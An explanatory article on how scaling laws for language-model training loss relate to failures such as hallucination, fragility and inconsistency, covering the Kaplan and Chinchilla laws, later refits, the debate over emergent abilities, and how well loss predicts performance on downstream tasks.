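# How scale affects the failures of language models, compared with training loss

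## What is training loss, and how does it fall with scale?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and that its developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The best models have very uneven abilities. With the help of AI, OpenAI has made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about how fluids flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this achievement with the failure of models from several leading companies to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

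Developers have improved such models largely by adding scale, which means more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text, and the computing power that the two together require. As scale grows, a model's training loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve that researchers can forecast. Whether the mistakes that people meet in use fall as dependably is a matter of dispute. Five kinds of mistake stand at the centre of it:

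- hallucination, a confident, plausible and false statement, such as an invented date or court case;
- unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down do not reflect what produced its answer;
- fragility, where a model answers a question correctly and then fails when someone rewords it;
- failure on long tasks, where a model loses track of work whose single steps it can do;
- inconsistency, a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

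### Predicting the next token

Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training collection of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Its tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

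Pretraining repeats this on vast amounts of real text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss measures the error. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. The training loss is the average over all the tokens.

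Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and suppose that each word is one token. Starting from "Marie", a model might give the remaining words these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| Next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| was | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| born | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Warsaw | 0.15 | 1.90 |

The surprises add up to 9.50 nats, so the loss on this sentence is 1.90 nats per token. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 6.7, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced 6.7 equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token. An online demonstration, *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, scores any text this way and colours each token by its surprise. Every token has the same weight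 in the average, so "Warsaw", which determines whether the sentence is true, counts no more than "in".

Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two chatbots built on the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if they behave differently. The loss also does not reflect test-time compute, the computing power a finished model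 uses to answer, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before replying.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and also varied the amount of text and computing power. Loss fell as a power law in network size, text and computing power, as long as neither of the other two was the limiting factor. In a power law of this kind, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always reduces the output by a fixed proportion. The relation appears as a straight line on a graph when both axes are logarithmic (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026).

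The lines were straight over more than six orders of magnitude, and they were shallow. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so using ten times as much multiplied the loss by 0.89. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but they noted that the lines have to flatten before the loss reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "Marie Curie was born in", one writer puts "Warsaw", another "Poland" and a third "1867", and more training can't make that choice fully predictable.

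Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula. At the company DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

E, fitted at 1.69 nats, is the irreducible loss, the average surprise that would remain for an ideal predictor of the same text. The second term, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the penalty for limited size. Even with perfect training, a network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The third term, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the penalty for limited training, since the network trains on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The second and third terms together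 make up the reducible loss. Because the exponents are small, halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the training penalty takes about 12 times as much text.

Researchers used the formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between network size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computing power, a larger network means less text. Under the 2020 laws, the best use of a budget ten times larger was 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the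 Pile, a public collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla's larger training set may have overlapped more with the test texts.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier advice to the 2020 study's use of one fixed-length training schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and to the small size of most of its models. Later analyses, which Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, trace part of the gap to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. It minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore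 now train some smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends.

### Ten times the computing power

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.0835 nats and a training penalty of 0.1632. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a total loss of 1.937. If computing power grows tenfold and the increase is split equally, parameters and text each grow by the square root of ten. The penalties then fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the total to 1.865. The table continues this calculation for two more steps.

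| Computing power | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the total loss by less than 4%, which brings the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5, but it lowers the reducible part by 29%. Quoting only one of these percentages can make scaling look nearly futile or quite powerful. Each further tenfold increase removes about the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the reductions shrink from 0.072 nats to 0.051 and then 0.036. Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the computing power. Enlarging only the network is even less effective. With the text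 held at 1.4 trillion tokens, even infinitely many parameters would leave the loss at 1.853, hardly better than the result of the first tenfold increase, which was balanced between parameters and text.

Loss therefore falls predictably but slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that when exponents are small, multiplying computing power many times over reduces loss only modestly. Far enough along the curve, the irreducible loss is much larger than the rest, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) observes that, by the formula, how a developer divides the computing budget then hardly affects the total. If a failure declines slowly as models grow, that alone does not distinguish it from loss.

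### How well the law has held up

The constants in the example have a known fault. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI questioned the published fit because it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the original paper's other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The researchers recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph, fitted the formula again and found two errors. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the training penalty by about 13% at typical sizes, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. The DeepMind team confirmed the second error.

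The refit restored the ratio of 20 and raised the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. The new constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, which falls to 1.921 with ten times the computing power. The reducible part falls by 34%, so the pattern holds. But the refit lowers the estimated reducible share of Chinchilla's loss from 13% to about 8%, which leaves less to gain. The irreducible loss is estimated from where a fitted curve would flatten, not measured directly, so a modest change in the fit can move it enough to alter any statement about the reducible part.

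Other checks of the formula have had more favorable results. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the law under three interpretations, and found no meaningful change in the constants or the ratio. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for scaling analysis, found that the five-constant formula extrapolated loss consistently better than a plain power law, and attributed the advantage to the formula's term for irreducible loss.

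The most demanding test of a scaling law is to predict a model's loss before training it. Marin, a group that trains models in the open, fitted a law to small models in its Delphi series and registered a prediction for the largest before training it on 600 billion tokens. That model has 25 billion parameters. According to a model card from the series, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the prediction was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less computing power than the run itself. On the curve in the worked example, an error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to a difference of only about 10% in computing power, so the forecast was good whether the error is measured in loss or in computing power.

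Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give a reason not to expect such accuracy every time. They took four published sets of training runs, including Marin's, and searched for all versions of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. Projected to 300 times the largest run in each set, these versions disagreed about the computing power needed to reach a given loss by factors of between 14 and 146. This is compatible with Marin's success. The curve is so flat that a small disagreement about loss becomes a very large one about computing power, and one careful team's accurate fit doesn't show that the data ruled out others.

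It is also unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating the law as a local description whose slope can differ from one regime to another. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the law from the end of training to every point in a run, and from loss to other measurements, across several network designs and training methods.

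These results all describe one training recipe at different scales, but a better recipe lowers the curve itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. Newer data gave the same performance with a twelfth of the computing power, and newer methods with a little over a quarter. The study measured performance with test questions because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a larger gain, where the company's own model matches the base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. It compares the models by bits per byte of text, a measure that works across different tokenizers.

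This is why loss can fall much faster over the years than the worked example suggests. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on a held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as evidence that pretraining has not stalled, and Kaplan responded with a falling curve for Anthropic's models. However, the charts plot loss against date, and over that time the laboratories changed their data and methods as well as their spending. The steeper decline is good evidence that base models have improved, but it does not show that a tenfold increase in computing power now reduces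 loss by more than it did.

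## What would it mean for failures to lag behind training loss?

To test whether failures lag behind training loss, it helps to write a failure rate in the same form as the law for loss:

F = F0 + K·C^(−b)

F is the share of attempts on which a model shows a given failure. C is the training compute, as a multiple of that used in some starting run. F0 is the part of the failure rate that no amount of compute removes, K is the removable part in the starting run, and b sets how fast the removable part shrinks as C grows.

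Real failure rates need not follow this formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that sudden jumps, noisy metrics and differences between training pipelines frequently break the pattern in realistic settings. The formula is still useful for separating three claims that are easy to confuse.

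### Three versions of the claim

One claim is that failure rates fall slowly, meaning that b is small. Halving the removable part of a failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times the computing power, which is about 10 times if b = 0.3 and about 1,000 times if b = 0.1. For comparison, the exponent for Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.15, so halving that loss takes roughly 100 times the computing power. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the exponent is about 0.18. A failure with an exponent clearly below this range lags behind loss in the simplest sense.

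Another claim is that failures have an error floor, meaning that F0 is above zero. The failure rate may then stay unacceptably high even if the removable part shrinks quickly. The strongest claim is inverse scaling, where the failure becomes more frequent as models grow, so b is negative.

The table follows four invented failures that all start at 20%.

| Computing power | Fast, no floor (b = 0.3) | Slow, no floor (b = 0.1) | Floor of 12% (b = 0.3) | Inverse scaling (b = −0.05) |
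|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 times | 10.0% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 22.4% |
| 100 times | 5.0% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 25.2% |
| 1,000 times | 2.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 28.3% |

With ten times the computing power, the slow failure and the failure with a floor have practically the same rate. With a hundred times, the rates differ by 1.4 percentage points, and a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points at that level. But more computing power will eventually remove the slow failure, at some expense, while removing the other requires some change besides scale. Most published comparisons cover too few models over too narrow a range to tell the two cases apart.

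Inverse scaling can also mislead forecasters, because a failure rate cannot rise beyond 100% and may start to fall well before that. Jason Wei, who led the best-known early paper on sudden abilities, points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves steeply (Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*). Anyone who had tested only the models in the declining range would have wrongly predicted that larger models would do worse still.

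### Comparing a failure rate with a loss

Loss is measured in nats per token and a failure rate is a percentage, so only their relative changes can be compared. The result depends on whether the comparison uses total loss or reducible loss. In the table, the slow failure falls from 20% to 15.9% with ten times the computing power, a reduction of 21%. Over the same step, Chinchilla's total loss falls by less than 4% and its reducible loss by 29%. The failure therefore improves more than five times as fast as total loss, but more slowly than reducible loss.

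The fairer comparison is between the removable part of the failure rate and the reducible part of the loss. Both depend on an uncertain estimate of a floor, the level below which the failure rate or loss can't fall. It also matters whether a chart shows successes or failures, because a model that improves from 98% to 99% correct raises its success rate by about 1% but halves its failure rate.

Failures could fall to zero even if the training loss cannot. Much of the irreducible loss comes from harmless variety in what people write. A sum such as 15 + 23 has one right answer, and a model could always give it without being able to predict text perfectly.

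Finally, b measures the effect of scale only if the models differ in nothing else, which is rarely true of successive commercial chatbots.

### How the metric bends the curve

Many tasks require every step to be correct. If a task has n independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task correctly with probability p^n. When n is large, steady improvement in p leaves the task's success rate near zero until p is close to 1, and then the rate rises steeply.

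| Error rate per step | Failure rate, 10 steps | Failure rate, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the error per step falls from 10% to 1%, most 100-step tasks still fail. The next tenfold improvement, to 0.1%, cuts the failure rate from 63% to 9.5%. Once errors are rare, the failure rate is close to the number of steps times the error per step, so the two fall by the same proportion. Longer tasks therefore delay the improvement but don't permanently slow it. The same arithmetic links a model's accuracy per step to the length of task it can finish.

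This effect is central to a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Their mathematical model assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law as models grow. The chance of getting a token right is *e* raised to minus the loss, and the chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens. Plotted against model size, the chance of a fully correct answer stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though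 the loss falls smoothly.

They tested this on four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact match, where an answer counts only if every digit is right, the ability appeared abruptly as the models grew. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. Additional test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance under exact match, but the smaller test had too few questions to detect their rare successes.

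The pattern also held in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the top-ranked option, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but treat them as if they were because this approximation reproduces the published curves.

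Wei counters that exact match is often what users want, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38 and gets little help from 37. Performance on some BIG-Bench tasks also jumps under metrics that award partial credit, and on one of them, transcription into the phonetic alphabet, even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlates poorly with exact match, so edit distance is a poor measure of progress on that task.

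*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions the statistic that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below the threshold for a jump, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Other experiments have looked for jumps with continuous metrics from the start. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers and scored them by the loss on the worst token of each answer. The training runs still split into two separate groups, so the scoring did not cause the all-or-nothing outcome. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected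 from guessing until training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option had the same threshold.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later qualified the role of metrics in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, which followed the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step. On a test of school science, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with computing power for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to compare the right answer with the wrong options, the correlation was strong for only 40%. The wrong options also gain and lose probability as models grow, and the loss on the right answer does not measure those changes. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the strong correlation.

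Critics have shown that some jumps remain when the metric changes, but the p^n calculation still explains many others well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers as still divided over how unpredictable the jumps are. A flat curve under exact match is weak evidence for an error floor, because the error per step may still be falling. But even when the curve under edit distance improves smoothly, users may still be getting wrong answers. A fair test needs to measure both the answers users receive and the steps that produce them.

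### An average can hide the token that matters

If some failures lag behind training loss, the simplest explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, while a failure may depend on very few of them.

Suppose that one token in 1,000 decides whether an answer is right, and that the loss on this token falls from 2.0 to 0.1 nats. The model's chance of producing the right token then rises from 14% to 90%. If the loss on the other 999 tokens stays the same, the average loss falls by only 0.0019 nats. On Chinchilla's curve, about 5% more computing power would lower the loss by the same amount. Marin's forecast of its largest model's loss was accurate to 0.2%, a margin about twice as large as this change in loss.

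Conversely, with ten times the computing power, Chinchilla's whole expected loss reduction of 0.072 nats could come from better predictions of the other tokens, while the decisive token stays at 14%.

Decisive tokens occur in practice. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, analyzes how OpenAI's GPT-4o solved a competition mathematics problem. After each token of one solution, the researchers had the model finish the answer many times and counted the correct results. The initial success rate was 31%. The solution became likely to succeed when the model happened to write "negative", which it had given a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had 0.66. A later token made failure more likely again. Many other tokens had lower probabilities but made little difference to the result, so a token can matter a great deal without being surprising.

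These decisive tokens were often choices between valid methods. In one case, the model could clear the fractions in an equation in two equally valid ways, but reached the right answer more reliably with one of them. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes a starker case in an arithmetic task. A model trained on numbers up to a certain length was least certain at the few tokens where it had to process an extra digit, and whenever it got one of those wrong, the final answer was wrong too. Both studies show that such tokens exist, but neither shows how quickly models get better at them with scale.

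The average loss also depends heavily on tokens that rarely determine whether an answer is correct. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, found that 5% of the vocabulary, mostly very common tokens, accounts for about half of the total loss.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of how average loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill suddenly. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with the most frequently useful. If the probability that the k-th skill is useful is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a network that has learned the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. If each skill also takes the same number of examples to learn, a skill that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as much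 text. A failure caused by lacking a rare skill can then persist through a long, smooth decline in loss.

The theory worked well on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, where a network learned each subtask suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real text. In a series of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, predictions of some tokens improved at one particular model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several. If the theory holds, those tokens depend on several skills, and failures on them would decrease gradually.

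In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays on a plateau, drops within a short stretch of training and settles on a lower plateau. The drop comes at nearly the same point when training is repeated with a different random start. They could reconstruct the slope of the average loss from the distribution of these points and the average shape of a drop, whether they varied the training steps, the amount of text or the model size. Kaplan and colleagues had seen smooth improvement at each position in a passage of 1,024 tokens, but the loss at each position was an average over many passages.

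Failures that lag behind training loss can still end, but loss is a poor guide to when a particular one will. In experiments with small networks, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that loss curves could help to rank training runs by how early an ability would appear, but gave no advance warning of it. Measurements of a known precursor inside the network gave a warning about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared. The paper states that it has not established whether this method works on the largest models.

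### Low loss rewards imitation, errors included

A model can also reach a very low loss and still repeat falsehoods, because the loss measures how well it predicts text that people wrote, true or not. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the standard identity behind this, in which the expected loss is the irreducible loss plus a penalty for every difference between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in text. The penalty is zero only when those probabilities and frequencies match exactly.

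Suppose that of all texts that name Marie Curie's birthplace, 90% say Warsaw and 10% wrongly say Paris. A model that gives Warsaw a probability of 0.90 and Paris 0.10 has an average loss of 0.33 nats on that word. A more truthful model, with 0.99 for Warsaw and 0.01 for Paris, has a higher loss of 0.47 nats, so pretraining pushes it towards the first model's probabilities.

If the model picks words at random according to its probabilities, it will give the wrong answer, "Paris", one time in ten. More scale will only bring it closer to that rate, so 10% is an error floor. Always picking the most probable word removes the error when the true version is more common, but repeats it every time when the false version is. In that second case, a small model that has not yet learned the popular error might do better than a large one, which would be inverse scaling.

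The argument is weaker when the preceding text is careful, because frequencies depend on context. An ideal predictor given a careful encyclopedia article will predict a careful continuation. Post-training can also reward truth directly, so the argument applies in full only to base models. The statistical theory of hallucination includes a related argument about facts that are rare in the training text.

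### When the prompt leaves the answer open

Some tasks don't contain enough information for any model to get them right. Majumdar turns this observation into a reliability ceiling,

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where X is the prompt and Y is the wanted answer. H(Y), the entropy, measures the uncertainty about the answer before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes.

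For example, a library help desk might give one of eight equally common answers, an uncertainty of 3 bits. If a visitor asks when the library closes, and its two branches have different hours, two equally likely answers remain, or 1 bit. The prompt has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. This ceiling is a share of information and does not translate directly into a success rate. With two equally likely answers, the best possible guess is right only half the time, so F0, the floor in the formula for failures, is 50%. If the visitor names the branch, the ceiling rises to 1 and the floor disappears.

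The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can lose information about its source but can't add any. The model forms its internal state from the prompt, and its output from that state. The output therefore can't carry more information about the wanted answer than the prompt does, however large the model is.

Majumdar divides the gap between the ceiling and 1 into a resolvable part, which existing information could close, and a subjective part, where no fact settles the right answer. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have no gap. Medical diagnosis and factual questions have a resolvable gap, which more tests or retrieved documents can reduce. Creative writing has a subjective gap, which neither scale nor context removes. Adding context raises the ceiling by the share of uncertainty it resolves, up to the size of the resolvable gap.

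This accounts well for missing files, unstated preferences and ambiguous requests, but it is less convincing for knowledge of the world. The proof assumes that the model has no relevant information beyond the prompt, and Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of what the prompt leaves out. But training stores many facts in a model's parameters, and larger models can store more of them. "Where was Marie Curie born?" has a single answer, and a model that gets it wrong has failed to learn a fact that the ceiling does not prevent it from learning.

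The ceiling also depends on what counts as the same answer. Many different programs can meet one specification, so a coding task looks uncertain token by token, but its ceiling is 1 if any program that passes the tests is acceptable. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly, but offers indirect evidence from public benchmarks on which the best models have nearly equal scores. Those scores are close to perfect in mathematics but mostly well below the maximum in writing. This fits the theory, though inconsistent graders could also lower the writing scores.

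If every token has at least a probability ε of being an unacceptable error, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most *e*^(−εL). For 1,000 tokens and an error probability of one in a thousand, this bound is 37%. The bound is similar to p^n and assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier mistake. A model that checks and revises its work can break that assumption, and Majumdar shows that an outside checker which corrects mistakes along the way also slows the decline with length. Such checks work best where a mistake is visible soon after it happens, as in program code, and worst where quality depends on the whole output, as in a poem.

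## How well does training loss predict performance on tasks?

Researchers have looked for formulas that convert a model's loss into a score on downstream tasks, such as exam questions, reading comprehension or arithmetic. A laboratory that can forecast its next model's loss could then also forecast what that model will be able to do. These formulas have worked very well for averages over many tasks, but much less well for single tasks.

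### From loss to an average error rate

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections. When they plotted the average error rate on 17 tasks against the loss on held-out text, the points followed

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. At very high loss the error rate is close to ε. It falls as the loss falls, down to ε − k·e^(−γE), where E is the irreducible loss. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer in tokens, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation for exact-match answers.

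With the invented values ε = 0.9, k = 3 and γ = 1, Chinchilla's loss of 1.937 gives an error rate of 46.8%, and ten times the computing power, with a loss of 1.865, gives 43.5%. Even at the irreducible loss of 1.69, the error rate would be 34.6%. The removable part of the error falls from 12.1 to 8.9 percentage points, or by 27%, while the reducible loss falls by 29%. The two figures are close because the curve is nearly straight near the irreducible loss. Where this formula holds, the average error rate may have a floor, but its removable part shrinks almost in proportion to the reducible loss.

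Gadre and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and using it to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion, which took 20 times as much computing power as all the smaller runs combined. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must choose the sentence that best continues a description of an event.

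| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecasts are very accurate for the average but poor for most single tasks, partly because irregularities in single tasks largely cancel out in an average. The choice of tasks also helped, because Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of their 46 tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by at least ten points. The forecast was also fragile, and its error on the RedPajama average grew from 0.05% to 10.6% when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

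### Does the same loss mean the same ability?

A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training for longer. Du and colleagues tested whether such models also perform equally well on tasks, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tasks, models with the same loss had practically the same scores, whatever their size. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a better score.

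The correlation was weaker on MMLU, at −0.80. Scores on that test rise above chance only when loss falls below the threshold of about 2.2 mentioned earlier. A Chinese exam and a set of arithmetic word problems in two languages had the same threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, but these stayed close to chance on all four tests, so their results alone would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

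Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended the test to other ingredients of training, with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved stages of training runs. They compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. A shifted power law linked the two:

L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Each E is the irreducible loss on the corresponding text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text changed the curve a great deal. The curve hardly changed with the model's size, the length of text the model reads at once or the optimizer settings, even when the usual network design, a transformer, was replaced with Mamba, a very different design.

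Loss is a good guide for comparing models trained on the same text, but it can be badly misleading when their training texts differ. For example, two transformers, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. One was trained on C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. On the correct answers to MMLU questions, the C4 model had a loss of 5.33 and the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24. This is a serious limitation in practice because laboratories change their training text from one generation of models to the next.

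The loss on the correct answer also doesn't account for the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. One Mamba model fitted the curve on a set of harder science questions but never scored above chance. The rule about training text has exceptions too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 result that models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a method of adding layers to a network during training that changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

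### Forty-six tasks, one at a time

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks in the data from Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by the shape of the relation between loss and score. On 18 tasks, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups:

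- inverse: performance gets worse as loss falls;
- nonmonotonic: performance changes direction along the way;
- noisy: performance improves, but individual models scatter widely around the trend;
- trendless: no clear relation is visible;
- breakthrough: performance stays flat and then rises steeply, along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

Comparing models trained on different texts requires measuring their losses on a common validation text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the validation text was C4. The C4 models seemed better when the validation text was a collection of program code. On HellaSwag, the curves for the two training texts coincided when the validation text was C4 and separated when it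 was code.

A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains code and C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 needs much more training to reach the same loss on code as one trained on RedPajama, and by then it has also become better at ordinary English. Measuring a model's loss on different text changes its position on the chart but not its ability.

The trend on a task also depends on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and the trends clearly differed between the projects on three of them. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which offered a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range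 of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

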